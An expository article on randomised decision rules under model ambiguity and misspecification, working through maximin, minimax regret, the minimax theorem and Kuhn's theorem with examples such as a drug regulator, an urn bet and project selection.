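# Randomised decisions as a hedge against wrong models

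## Wrong models, decision criteria and randomised rules

A randomised decision rule assigns probabilities to actions and chooses one using a random device, such as a coin, that is independent of the rest of the world. Such rules have a long history in statistics, economics and control engineering, partly because they can protect a decision-maker whose model is wrong. Here, a model is a probability law for the consequences of each action.

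Randomising offers only limited protection against wrong models. A decision-maker who knew the right model could never do better on average by tossing a coin than by taking the best action, because the expected payoff of the toss is an average of the two actions' expected payoffs, which cannot exceed the larger of them. But when several models are possible and the decision-maker wants a result that holds up under all of them, a coin with well-chosen odds can sometimes guarantee a higher expected payoff than any single action.

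### The decision problem

In its simplest form, a decision problem has a list of actions, a list of models and a payoff for each pairing of the two. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, writes the payoff as $w(c,s)$, where $c$ is an action and $s$ is a "state of nature", one way the world might be. A state can stand for a whole model, in which case $w(c,s)$ is the average payoff from $c$ if that model is true.

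Many decisions come in stages, and the usual mathematical form for those is the Markov decision process. At each period the decision-maker observes the current state (a patient's condition, say), takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model is the full table of these probabilities. A policy is a plan that says what to do after each possible history of observations. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a map from histories to probabilities of actions, and scores a policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$ by its expected discounted reward,

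$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at period $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

One of his small examples shows why histories matter. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise; the other action has these odds reversed. Both states lead back to the start. An agent that knows $p$ can always repeat the better action. If it knows only that $p$ is 0 or 1, it can find out which by trying an action once, but it needs a policy that depends on the past to use what it learned.

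### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, gives the example of a regulator, Alice, who must decide whether to approve a new drug for the whole United States. The manufacturer has run a proper randomised trial, but only in Pennsylvania.

If Alice knew the recovery rate of American patients under each treatment, she would face what economists call risk. She would not know whether a particular patient would recover, but she would know the odds and could pick the treatment with the higher expected payoff.

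Suppose instead that she can list several candidate models but has no weights for them that she trusts. This is ambiguity, and the list is her ambiguity set. More data of the same kind need not shrink it. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) considers a preschool experiment in which 67 per cent of the treated children and 49 per cent of the control group later finished high school. Without assumptions about which parents would enrol their children or how individual children respond, the graduation rate could be anything from 16 to 100 per cent if a government offered the programme to everyone and let parents decide.

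Misspecification means that the true law differs from every model under consideration, or from the nominal model, the one the decision-maker would use if forced to pick one. Alice faces this problem if all her models assume the drug has the same effect in Pennsylvania as in the country. Adusumilli points out that no refinement of the statistics would help her, because the gap between the state and the country would remain however flexibly she described the distribution of outcomes in Pennsylvania.

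She could of course add models in which the two effects differ, which turns some of her misspecification back into ambiguity. But she can add only what she thinks of. Standard decision theory, as Manski says, deals in "known unknowns" and assumes that the list of possible truths is complete. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop that assumption. Their decision-maker starts from a set $Q$ of models with some scientific motivation and values an option $f$ by

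$$V(f)=\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+\min_{q\in Q}c(p,q)\Big\}.$$

The outer minimum runs over all probability laws $p$, including ones nobody has proposed. Each law carries a penalty $c$ that depends on its distance, usually measured by relative entropy, from the nearest model in $Q$, so far-fetched laws weigh less in the minimum. If the penalty is zero inside $Q$ and infinite outside it, the formula reduces to the worst case over $Q$, and the decision-maker behaves as though the true law must be in $Q$. The separation is fairly new in the axiomatic literature and, according to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), is largely absent from the foundational works.

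### Three criteria on one table

Alice has three options and two models. Under the first model, the drug works as well everywhere as it did in Pennsylvania, while under the second it works much worse elsewhere. The numbers below are invented and count recoveries per hundred patients.

| Action | Works as in Pennsylvania | Works poorly elsewhere | Expected value, weight 0.6 on first model | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
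|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, full dose | 80 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| New drug, half dose | 64 | 38 | 53.6 | 38 | 16 |
| Old treatment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

To calculate expected value under a prior, Alice must assign a weight to each model. With a weight of 0.6 on the first model, she approves the full dose, as she would with any weight above 0.4. Below 0.4, she keeps the old treatment.

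Ranking actions by their worst-case value requires no weights on the models. For each action, Alice finds the lowest payoff over the ambiguity set, then chooses the action whose lowest payoff is highest (the maximin criterion). She can be thought of as playing against an opponent, "nature", who picks the model after learning her rule. She therefore keeps the old treatment, which guarantees a payoff of 50.

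An action's regret is how far it falls short of the action the decision-maker would have chosen had she known the truth. The old treatment has a regret of 30 recoveries if the drug works everywhere, the full dose has a regret of 20 if it does not, and the half dose never has a regret above 16. A decision-maker who minimises the largest regret therefore picks the half dose. Each criterion leads to a different action here because of the particular numbers. However, Manski (2019) notes in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that worst-case value and worst-case regret agree only in special cases, in particular when the best attainable payoff is the same under every model.

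Ranking options by their largest regret is awkward because the ranking can depend on options that would not be chosen. In the same table, removing the old treatment, which Alice was not going to choose anyway, lowers the best payoff under the second model from 50 to 38. The largest regret of the full dose then falls to 8, and Alice prefers the full dose to the half dose. Some theorists think this dependence disqualifies the criterion. Manski argues that independence from unchosen options is no virtue in itself. He judges a criterion by how well it serves the decision-maker's welfare, and by that standard the objection is much weaker.

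### Fixed and randomised rules

A fixed rule specifies one action in each situation, while a randomised rule assigns probabilities to the actions, so its expected payoff under any model is the weighted average of their payoffs. Suppose Alice chooses the full dose with probability 0.6 and the old treatment with probability 0.4. Her expected payoff is 68 under the first model and 38 under the second, and her expected regret is 12 under both. Every fixed rule in the table has a regret of at least 16 under one of the models.

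The same lottery is a poor choice by worst-case value, since it guarantees only 38, while the old treatment guarantees 50. No lottery over these actions can guarantee more than 50, because no action yields more than 50 under the second model. The gain from randomising, meaning the best worst-case value among randomised rules minus the best among fixed ones, is therefore zero in this table.

The gain from randomising is large in an example Manski gave in 2009. A disease called x-pox kills everyone who goes without effective treatment. Exactly one of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and there is no time to experiment. Always using the same treatment has a worst-case survival rate of zero. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives each patient a one-half chance of surviving, whichever treatment works. These figures assume that which treatment works does not depend on how the coin lands.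 The minimax theorem from game theory covers how much such mixing can guarantee in general.

### One draw at the start, or a fresh draw at each step

In a problem with several stages, the decision-maker can randomise in two ways. They can draw a complete plan at the beginning and then follow it, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Or they can draw a new action at each step, with probabilities that may depend on the history so far, which is a behaviour strategy. Grand-Clément's randomised policies are behaviour strategies.

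Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that, with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that produces the same outcome probabilities, and every behaviour strategy has a mixed strategy that does the same. Perfect recall means that the player remembers everything she knew at earlier moves and every choice she made at them. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, remark that textbooks usually give only this half of the result. Kuhn also proved the converse, that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, then the game must have perfect recall.

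A single draw among whole plans is easy to convert into a separate draw each year. Suppose a hospital chooses a treatment in each of two years by drawing one of three plans: the new drug in both years with probability 0.5, the new drug and then the old treatment with probability 0.3, or the old treatment in both years with probability 0.2. With yearly draws, the probability of each action at a given point is its share of the total probability of the plans that could have led there. In the first year, the new drug gets 0.8. After a year of the new drug, it gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After a year of the old treatment, the hospital stays with the old treatment for certain. Multiplying the yearly probabilities for each plan gives back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

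If the hospital loses its records between the years, the second draw must have the same odds whatever happened in the first year, and no choice of odds reproduces the original mixture. The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* contain a minimal example of this failure and an example of the reverse, where a mixture of plans cannot reproduce separate randomisation at each move. In the reverse case, the decision-maker cannot tell whether a move is the first or the second. Any fixed plan therefore repeats the same action, so a mixture of plans can never produce "left, then right", whereas tossing a fair coin at each move produces that sequence a quarter of the time.

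A version of the equivalence also holds outside games. *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* (2022) proves it for control problems with a single decision-maker. The idea is to make all the random draws in advance, which leaves a fixed policy that consults them. For one-off statistical problems, *On the risk-equivalence of two methods of randomization in statistics* shows that, under fairly general conditions, drawing a whole decision rule before the data arrive carries the same risk as drawing an action after seeing them. However, Main and Randour (2022) stress in *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* that Kuhn's theorem relies on unlimited memory of past observations. Computer systems have only finite memory, and the equivalence fails for them.

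For a worst-case decision-maker, a plan that is best at the start may not remain best later, as Aryal and Stauber (2014) show in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*. Kuhn's theorem does not rule this out, because it is about outcomes. For someone who maximises expected value under a single prior, the best initial plan does remain best at every later point that the prior allows. Recast as a decision under uncertainty, their example has three possible situations, L, R and O. The decision-maker is nearly sure of R, but allows that a small probability $\varepsilon$ may be spread in any way over the three. In O there is nothing to decide and the payoff is −1. In L and R, which the decision-maker cannot tell apart, there are two options. M gives 0 in L and 101 in R, and N gives 101 in L and 100 in R.

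Before anything happens, the worst place for the stray probability is O, whatever the decision-maker intends to do. The plan therefore only has to account for R, where M is best. Once the decision-maker learns that O has not occurred, the worst place becomes L, where M pays nothing. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/102, the best rule is now to play M with probability 1/102 and N otherwise, which pays the same in L as in R. The decision-maker thus switches from always playing M to almost always playing N, even though the original plan already provided for O not occurring. In this example, the plan and the later choice agree if the ambiguity set is rectangular, that is, if nature may choose separately at each stage.

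### What randomising is not

Alice's half dose shows why a lottery differs from an intermediate action. An intermediate action has its own row in the payoff table, and the entries can take any value. The half dose has payoffs of 64 and 38, slightly worse than the 65 and 40 from a fair coin toss between the full dose and the old treatment, but with different pharmacology it could have been better than both. In the x-pox case, the compromise of giving a patient both treatments at once is fatal, so both its payoffs are zero, while a coin toss between the treatments still offers even odds.

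Splitting a population is more similar to randomising. Manski calls it diversified treatment, and in his 2009 paper a health agency facing x-pox gives each treatment to half the community, so exactly half survive. If the agency instead tossed one coin for everybody, the expected number of survivors would be the same, but everyone would live or everyone would die. The two policies have the same worst-case value because it is averaged over the coin toss, though most people would distinguish between them. An individual patient cannot be split, so she can only use the coin.

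The arithmetic of the two is nevertheless the same whenever welfare simply adds up across people. If the status quo yields a known welfare $W$, and the innovation something between $L$ and $U$ with $L<W<U$, then assigning a fraction $\delta$ of people to the innovation risks a regret of $(1-\delta)(U-W)$ if it is better and $\delta(W-L)$ if it is worse. Setting the two equal gives Manski's minimax-regret fraction,

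$$\delta=\frac{U-W}{U-L}.$$

With Alice's figures for the full dose and the old treatment, this is 30/50, which matches the 0.6 in her lottery. In the 2026 paper, Manski considers the case where both treatments are uncertain and any combination of values within their bounds is possible. Minimising regret again leads to a split. Maximising worst-case welfare does not, because in the worst case both treatments are at their lower bounds, so the planner gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound.

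A split also lets the planner compare the two groups, which a single toss for everybody does not. In Manski's example, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 years of high school on average, and a new preparatory programme might yield anything from 0 to 4 years. The formula assigns 32.5 per cent of the first cohort to the programme. As results come in and the bounds tighten, the share for later cohorts rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent.

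The objections to splitting are partly ethical. People who look identical to the planner have equal chances beforehand but receive different treatments, and Manski grants that democracies ordinarily insist on equal treatment, with exceptions such as draft lotteries and random tax audits. Random treatment is also hard to defend in medical practice, and Grand-Clément wonders how one would explain it to practitioners. Sometimes splitting also achieves nothing. Governments could impose different carbon rules on different emitters, but all emissions affect the global climate, so no part of the world would be protected from a mistake. A government could still choose its climate policy by lot, but everyone would then be subject to the policy drawn.

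## How mixing raises the guaranteed payoff

### A bet on an urn

In the x-pox example, the coin toss helps because each treatment works exactly where the other fails. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) reduce this situation to a bet in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*. An urn contains red and blue balls in unknown numbers. A player names a colour and draws one ball, then pays a dollar if the ball has that colour and receives a dollar if it does not.

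A model here is a value of $q$, the share of red balls, and the ambiguity set contains every $q$ from 0 to 1. If the player names red, all the balls might be red, so the worst-case value is −1. The same holds for blue. A player who considers only fixed rules and cares only about worst-case value would therefore be as willing to hand over a dollar as to play.

Suppose instead that the player names red with probability $p$. The name and the ball match with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, so the expected payoff is

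$$u(p,q)=\big[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\big]-\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=-(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

and the player's problem is

$$\max_{0\le p\le 1}\ \min_{0\le q\le 1}\ -(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If $p$ is above one half, the payoff falls as $q$ rises, so the worst urn is all red and the payoff is $-(2p-1)$. If $p$ is below one half, the worst urn is all blue and the payoff is $-(1-2p)$. The worst-case payoff is therefore $-|2p-1|$. Without randomising, $p$ is 0 or 1, and the worst case is a loss of one dollar. Randomising with $p=1/2$ raises the worst-case payoff to zero, its highest value.

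The coin makes the probability of a match one half for every $q$, since $q/2+(1-q)/2=1/2$, without revealing anything about the urn. Delage and colleagues treat the result as equivalent to a bet on an urn known to hold equal numbers of red and blue balls. This equivalence relies on their explicit assumption that the player cares only about the overall probabilities of winning and losing, and not about whether they come from the coin or the urn.

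### The geometry of mixing

The expected payoff is linear in $q$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range, and only the all-red and all-blue urns matter. Each rule can then be drawn as a point whose first coordinate is its payoff from the all-red urn and whose second is its payoff from the all-blue urn. Naming red is the point (−1, 1) and naming blue is (1, −1). The randomised rules make up the line segment between them, with the fair coin at the midpoint, (0, 0). A rule's guaranteed payoff is its smaller coordinate, which is 0 for the fair coin and −1 for each endpoint.

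In general, for two rules with payoffs $a_j$ and $b_j$ under model $j$, and a probability $\delta$ of using the first,

$$\min_j\big[\delta a_j+(1-\delta)b_j\big]\ \ge\ \delta\min_j a_j+(1-\delta)\min_j b_j.$$

The right-hand side evaluates each rule under its own worst model, while the left-hand side must evaluate both under the same model. If the two rules do badly under different models, each raises the average where the other's payoff is low, so the mixture can have a higher minimum payoff than either rule.

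When Alice, the drug regulator, had three options, a lottery did not raise her worst-case value. Suppose she now has a fourth, a rival drug that does best in the conditions that would weaken the first drug. The figures are again invented recoveries per hundred patients.

| Rule | Works as in Pennsylvania | Works poorly elsewhere | Worst-case value | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
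| New drug, full dose | 80 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| New drug, half dose | 64 | 38 | 38 | 51 |
| Old treatment | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rival drug | 40 | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Full dose with probability 3/8, rival drug with probability 5/8 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The four actions are four points in the plane. By randomising among them, Alice can reach any point in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all four. The points that guarantee her at least $v$ are those whose coordinates are both at least $v$, and they form a quarter-plane with its corner at $(v,v)$. As $v$ rises, the corner moves up the diagonal, and the best guarantee is the highest $v$ at which the quarter-plane still touches the hull. Here it last touches the hull at (55, 55), on the edge between the full dose and the rival drug. If it had last touched at one of the four original points, a fixed rule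 would have guaranteed as much as any lottery.

When the best point lies between two rules, the odds follow from setting the payoffs under the two models equal. With payoffs $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$,

$$\delta=\frac{b_2-b_1}{(a_1-a_2)+(b_2-b_1)}.$$

For the full dose and the rival drug, this is 30/80, or 3/8. With more models, the picture has one dimension for each model, but the construction is the same.

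### The minimax theorem and the least favourable prior

Alice can check that 55 is the limit by looking at the problem from nature's side. Let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff of action $i$ under model $j$, $x_i$ the probability that the decision-maker chooses action $i$, and $w_j$ a weight on model $j$, with the weights adding up to one. For any finite table of payoffs,

$$\max_x\min_w\sum_{i,j}x_i a_{ij}w_j\;=\;\min_w\max_x\sum_{i,j}x_i a_{ij}w_j\;=\;v.$$

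The left-hand side is the best worst-case payoff among randomised rules. The right-hand side is the best average payoff the decision-maker can achieve when the models are weighted by the least favourable prior, which is the weighting that makes this best average as low as possible.

Von Neumann proved the equality, now known as the minimax theorem, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). The French mathematician Émile Borel had suspected that some games would have no such common value even with randomisation, according to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*. The theorem attracted little attention until von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory in 1944.

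One direction is easy. A rule that pays at least $v$ under every model pays at least $v$ under every weighted average of them, so the left-hand side cannot exceed the right. The other direction can be read off the picture, which also yields the prior:

1. Let $v$ be the best worst-case value. No point of the convex hull has all its coordinates above $v$, or its rule would guarantee more.
2. The hull and the region where every coordinate exceeds $v$ are therefore two convex sets that do not overlap, so a line can separate them (a plane or hyperplane when there are more models).
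3. The line has an equation $\sum_j w_jz_j=v$, where $z_j$ is the payoff under model $j$. None of the $w_j$ can be negative, because the upper region extends without limit in every coordinate. Rescaled to add up to one, they are a prior.
4. Every point in the hull lies on or below the line, so no rule averages more than $v$ under this prior.

For Alice, the separating line runs along the edge between the full dose and the rival drug. The coordinates of each point on it add up to 110, so the least favourable prior gives each model a weight of one half. With that prior, the full dose and the rival drug both average 55 and the other two actions average less. No lottery can therefore average more than 55, so none can guarantee more than 55.

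This also explains why the best mixture often has the same payoff under several models. Its payoff is at least $v$ under each model and averages exactly $v$ under the least favourable prior, so it must be exactly $v$ under every model to which that prior gives positive weight. A higher payoff under any of them would pull the average above $v$. The payoff can be higher under models with zero weight. If Alice added a third model in which the full dose saved 90 patients and the rival drug saved 85, the same lottery would save about 87 on average under that model, and her guarantee would still be 55.

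The least favourable prior is calculated from the payoff table, so changing a payoff can change it, and it need not match anyone's beliefs about the world. It also does not determine the odds by itself. A decision-maker who held equal weights would be indifferent between the full dose, the rival drug and every mixture of the two, but only the 3/8 to 5/8 mixture guarantees 55. With Alice's earlier weight of 0.6 on the first model, that mixture would average 5 fewer recoveries than the full dose.

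The argument from separating sets is a later way of understanding the result. Kjeldsen (2001) argues in *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that in 1928 von Neumann did not yet see the theorem as part of the theory of linear inequalities. The proof in the 1944 book was completely different from his first.

The statistician Abraham Wald brought the theorem into statistics. In his version of the game, nature picks the probability law that generates the data, and the statistician picks a decision rule, which assigns an action to each possible set of data. Nature's payoff is the statistician's expected loss, or "risk", so a statistician who wants a guarantee minimises the maximum risk. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game*, a mixed strategy for nature is a probability measure over the possible laws, and a mixed strategy for the statistician is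 a randomised decision rule.

Statistical problems often involve infinitely many laws, so a theorem about finite tables does not cover them. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, therefore first extended the known results on two-person games, then applied them separately to discrete and continuous data. He published a book with the same title in 1950. His research in the short time he lived afterwards centred on the role of randomisation in decisions, according to a University of St Andrews biography.

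Taking the minimum over models can also be justified without a game. Delage and Saif, who study indivisible choices, note that in their problems it follows from assumptions about how the decision-maker regards ambiguity.

### Five projects with uncertain odds

Because the urn is symmetrical, a fair coin is the obvious answer. Delage and colleagues also give an example in which the right odds are harder to guess. A manager must choose one of five projects, each with a low and a high possible net present value, in millions of dollars. Under the nominal model, each project's two outcomes are equally likely.

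| Project | Low value | High value | Nominal expected value | Worst-case value | Probability in best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.05 | 47% |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | −0.10 | 30% |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | −0.51 | 23% |

The true probabilities may differ from one half, and by more for projects with higher nominal values. If $\mu_i$ is the nominal expected value of project $i$, the probability of its low outcome is

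$$p_i^L=\tfrac12+\min\{0.3\mu_i,\tfrac12\}\,z_i,\qquad -1\le z_i\le 1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^5|z_i|\le 1.$$

Nature can thus shift the odds only by a limited total amount. If it uses the whole amount on project 3, 4 or 5, that project is certain to have its low outcome, but the odds for the other four stay at their nominal values.

The best fixed choice guarantees a payoff of 0.50, and the best mixture guarantees 1.48, nearly three times as much. Delage and colleagues name project 5 as the best fixed choice, but according to their own table it is project 1, because project 5's payoff can fall to −0.51.

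The mixture averages 2.31 under the nominal model. If nature uses its budget against project 3, the project's expected value falls by 1.78, but the manager chooses it only 47 per cent of the time, so the mixture's average falls by about 0.83. Using the budget against project 4 or project 5 lowers the average by almost exactly the same amount, because projects whose values can fall further get smaller probabilities.

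Nature can also divide its budget so that no rule has an expected value above about 1.48. To do this, it puts about 14 per cent on project 3, 42 per cent on project 4 and 44 per cent on project 5. Each of these three projects then has an expected value of about 1.48, while projects 1 and 2 are worth 0.52 and 0.92. This division and the manager's mixture form a saddle point, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

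The gain is this large partly because single projects score so poorly on the worst-case criterion here. Project 1 never has an expected value above 0.54, so the mixture is better under every model in the set. But if the nominal model is right, the manager gives up some expected value by mixing, since project 5 would be worth 3.06 and the mixture 2.31.

These figures come from the revision of April 2018, when *Management Science* accepted the paper. In their August 2016 draft, Delage and colleagues used different payoffs and reported a worst-case value of 0.2168 for the best fixed choice and 0.5547 for a mixture of projects 1 to 4 with probabilities of 57, 22, 13 and 8 per cent. The figure of 0.5547 cannot be right, because the mixture averages only about 0.54 under the nominal model, which is in the ambiguity set.

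### An urn with many colours

Banks and engineers often judge uncertain payoffs by risk measures other than expected value, many of which give extra weight to bad outcomes. Delage and colleagues ask whether randomising can still help a decision-maker who uses one of these measures.

They call a risk measure ambiguity-averse if it ranks one option as no worse than another in two cases: when the first option's possible distributions are a subset of the second's, and when the first is no worse under each model. They prove that if such a measure also ranks more money above less, and a sure extra dollar lowers the risk by exactly one dollar, then it follows a worst-case rule, in which an option's risk is its highest risk under any model in the ambiguity set.

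Their main theorem is that for every such measure that also meets a mild continuity condition, some decision problem has a randomised rule that is strictly better than every fixed one. The condition, called the Lebesgue property, is that when a sequence of payoff distributions converges, their risks converge to the risk of the limit. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of some quantity, such as the contents of an urn, is completely unknown.

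The proof uses an urn with $K$ colours in unknown proportions. The player again loses a dollar if the ball has the named colour and wins a dollar otherwise. If the player names a colour without randomising, every ball might be that colour, so the worst case is a certain loss of a dollar. A player who picks the colour with a fair $K$-sided die loses with probability $1/K$ and wins with probability $(K-1)/K$, whatever the urn contains. As $K$ grows, this lottery approaches a certain gain of a dollar. By the continuity condition, its risk approaches the risk of that certain gain, which is lower than the risk of a certain loss. So for some finite $K$, using the die is strictly better than naming a fixed colour.

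Two colours are enough for a player who cares about expected value, but a more cautious player may need many more. One such player might judge a bet by the average of its worst 10 per cent of outcomes. With ten colours or fewer, the die loses at least 10 per cent of the time, so this average is still −1 and the die is no improvement. With 20 colours, it loses 5 per cent of the time and the average rises to 0. Judging a bet only by its worst possible outcome fails the continuity condition, and no number of colours is enough for a player who does so, because a loss of one dollar always remains possible.

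We can infer little about any particular problem from the theorem, because its proof can use a very ambiguous urn. The theorem also applies only to actions that can't be blended, such as naming red or blue. Delage and colleagues suggest that vehicle routing, appointment scheduling and similar problems might benefit, but they leave open by how much.

### How much indivisible choices can gain

Delage and Saif (2018), in *The Value of Randomized Solutions in Mixed-Integer Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, take up that question for problems in which at least some decisions must be whole numbers, such as whether to build a warehouse. In their introductory example, a company must serve two towns by building a facility in one or both. Each facility costs $f$, and transport between the towns costs $c$ per unit. The company knows only that total demand will not exceed $d$.

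If $f$ is greater than $cd$, a second facility costs more than it could save in transport. Wherever the company builds its one facility, all the demand might arise in the other town, so the worst-case cost is $f+cd$. If it chooses the town by tossing a fair coin, each unit of demand has an even chance of needing transport, and the worst-case expected cost is $f+cd/2$. The saving approaches 25 per cent as $f$ falls towards $cd$.

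The same figure appears if the company pretends it can build half a facility in each town. It pays for one facility in total, and half of all demand needs transport. Optimisers call this kind of pretence a convex relaxation. Delage and Saif prove that, as long as the cost function and the risk measure are convex, randomising can never save more than the difference between the best fixed decision and the best decision in the relaxed problem.

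The limit is exact when the decision-maker cares about expected cost, the cost is linear in the decision apart from a constant, and the relaxation allows only averages of real decisions. The relaxed solution then also shows how to randomise, because its fractions are the average decision that the lottery must produce. For example, half a facility in each of two towns becomes an even chance of building in one or the other. With $n$ decision variables, some optimal lottery uses at most $n+1$ different decisions.

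Delage and Saif find good lotteries in larger problems with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. One step looks for new demand patterns on which the current lottery does badly, and the other looks for new decisions that do well against the current worst distribution. They tested the method on artificial but realistic problems. In their 2019 revision, they report that randomising cut the worst-case expected cost by up to 47 per cent in some assignment problems, though it saved less in facility location. The 47 per cent is the best result from constructed cases, so it does not indicate what a typical company would save.

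### What the guarantee covers

In all these examples, the guarantee applies to the average over the possible coin tosses. The player still wins or loses a dollar on any single play of the two-colour urn, but over repeated plays the actual average tends to approach the guaranteed one. Over 100 plays with a fresh toss each time, on urns filled beforehand, the player's total has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 10 dollars, whatever the urns contain. A player who names red every time would lose all 100 dollars if none of the urns contained red.

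The manager chooses only once. If the draw selects project 5, the guarantee of 1.48 no longer applies. Project 5 has a worst-case value of −0.51, while project 1's is still 0.50. A manager who applies the worst-case criterion again would want to abandon the draw and take project 1, or perhaps draw again.

Delage and colleagues discuss this difficulty using a different risk measure. A manager could avoid it by having someone else carry out the draw, signing a contract that penalises departing from it, or announcing the plan publicly. They accept that some people will instead reject any criterion that creates such a temptation.

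## When a randomised rule is no worse and when a fixed one is as good

The manager with five projects gained a great deal from a lottery, while Alice, with her original three options, gained nothing. Neither of them lost anything by having a lottery available. This is true in general, and the proof takes one line. Let $V(x)$ be the worst-case value of choosing each action $i$ with probability $x_i$, and let $V(i)$ be the worst-case value of simply choosing action $i$. A simple choice is the special case in which $x_i=1$, so

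$$\max_x V(x)\ \ge\ \max_i V(i),$$

because adding candidates to a list cannot lower the highest score on it. Delage and colleagues use the same argument, treating a fixed choice as a random one that ignores whatever number the random device produces.

### What the proof takes for granted

The inequality applies to the best lottery, but an arbitrary one can guarantee less than the best fixed rule. For example, if Alice tosses a fair coin to choose between the full dose and the old treatment, she guarantees only 40 recoveries, while the old treatment alone guarantees 50. A mixture of two rules still always guarantees at least as much as the worse of the two.

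The available lotteries must also include the fixed rules. Suppose a trial protocol requires Alice to give the full dose with a probability of at least 10 per cent. The most she can then guarantee is $0.1\times30+0.9\times50=48$, which is less than she could guarantee with a fixed rule that the protocol forbids.

Two more premises concern how the coin enters the calculation. The manager's mixture of projects 3, 4 and 5 guaranteed 1.48 million dollars on average over the draw, against odds that nature had to set before the draw. If the board instead judges the manager by the worst draw, the relevant figure is project 5's worst-case value of −0.51. If nature can wait for the draw and then spend its whole budget on the chosen project, the mixture averages

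$$0.47(-0.05)+0.30(-0.10)+0.23(-0.51)\approx-0.17.$$

Project 1 guarantees 0.50 in either case. The inequality still holds, because the manager can put all the probability on project 1. But randomising with the odds that were best under the original conditions is now worse than making a fixed choice.

Finally, the proof assumes that randomising uses no resources. With the rival drug available, Alice's lottery guaranteed 55 recoveries per hundred, against 50 for the best single treatment. If running the lottery took staff time that could have produced more than five extra recoveries per hundred, she would do better without it. If every randomised rule took that much staff time, including one that always gave the same treatment, even the best randomised rule would do worse than the best fixed one.

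### Expected value under one prior

A decision-maker who weights the models by a prior and maximises expected value never needs a coin. Let $\bar a_i$ be the average payoff of action $i$ under the prior. A lottery's average payoff is

$$\sum_i x_i\bar a_i\ \le\ \max_i\bar a_i,$$

since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If one action is strictly best, every lottery that gives any probability to another action is strictly worse. If several actions tie for best, the decision-maker can mix them without loss, but also without gain.

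The argument holds for any prior, including the least favourable one, under which Alice was indifferent between the full dose, the rival drug and any mixture of the two.

### Convex losses and actions that can be averaged

Many decisions are quantities, such as a dose, a price or an estimate, and the decision-maker can choose a value in between. Suppose that for every model $m$ the loss $L(a,m)$ is convex in the action $a$, meaning that the loss from an average of two actions is no more than the average of their losses. Suppose also that the set of actions is convex, so that an average of permitted actions is itself permitted. Any lottery over actions then has a mean action $\bar a$, and Jensen's inequality gives

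$$L(\bar a,m)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[L(a,m)]\qquad\text{for every }m.$$

The mean action is at least as good as the lottery under each model, so it is also at least as good in the worst case and under any prior. Its maximum regret is no greater either, because regret is the loss under a model minus an amount that does not depend on the action. The statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann used this argument for estimation problems in 1950.

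In a paper for the Fifth Berkeley Symposium, Hajek applies the same step to a statistician's data. If a summary of the data contains everything relevant to the decision, the remaining detail is noise, and a rule that depends on it is in effect randomised. Averaging the decision over that noise never raises the maximum risk when the loss and the set of decisions are convex.

A small example shows how much depends on the set of actions. A decision-maker picks $u$, nature picks $w$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $(u+w)^2$. If $u$ must be −1 or 1, nature can match its sign, and either fixed choice risks a loss of 4. With a fair coin between them, the expected loss is

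$$\tfrac12(1+w)^2+\tfrac12(-1+w)^2=1+w^2,$$

which is at most 2. These odds are the best available, because if nature tosses its own fair coin between $w=-1$ and $w=1$, both actions have an expected loss of 2. If the decision-maker may also choose $u=0$, the loss is $w^2$, which is at most 1.

For any lottery over $u$ with mean $\bar u$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(u+w)^2]=(\bar u+w)^2+\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The coin's risk therefore exceeds the risk of choosing its mean by exactly the coin's variance, here 1. The coin helps only when its mean is not a permitted action. Suppose the permitted actions are −1, 0.2 and 1. Choosing 0.2 has a risk of $1.2^2=1.44$, which is lower than that of the coin between −1 and 1. Choosing 0.2 with probability 5/6 and −1 with probability 1/6 brings the mean to zero and cuts the risk to 1.2. A single intermediate action may therefore reduce the value of randomising without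 removing it.

Delage and colleagues prove a similar result for convex risk measures when the probabilities are known. The random device can be pictured as a wheel marked from 0 to 1. Turning the wheel before spinning it does not change the odds, so every turned version of a lottery has the same risk. Averaging the payoffs over all possible turns, outcome by outcome, gives a fixed blend that no longer depends on the wheel. By convexity, the blend is no riskier than the lottery.

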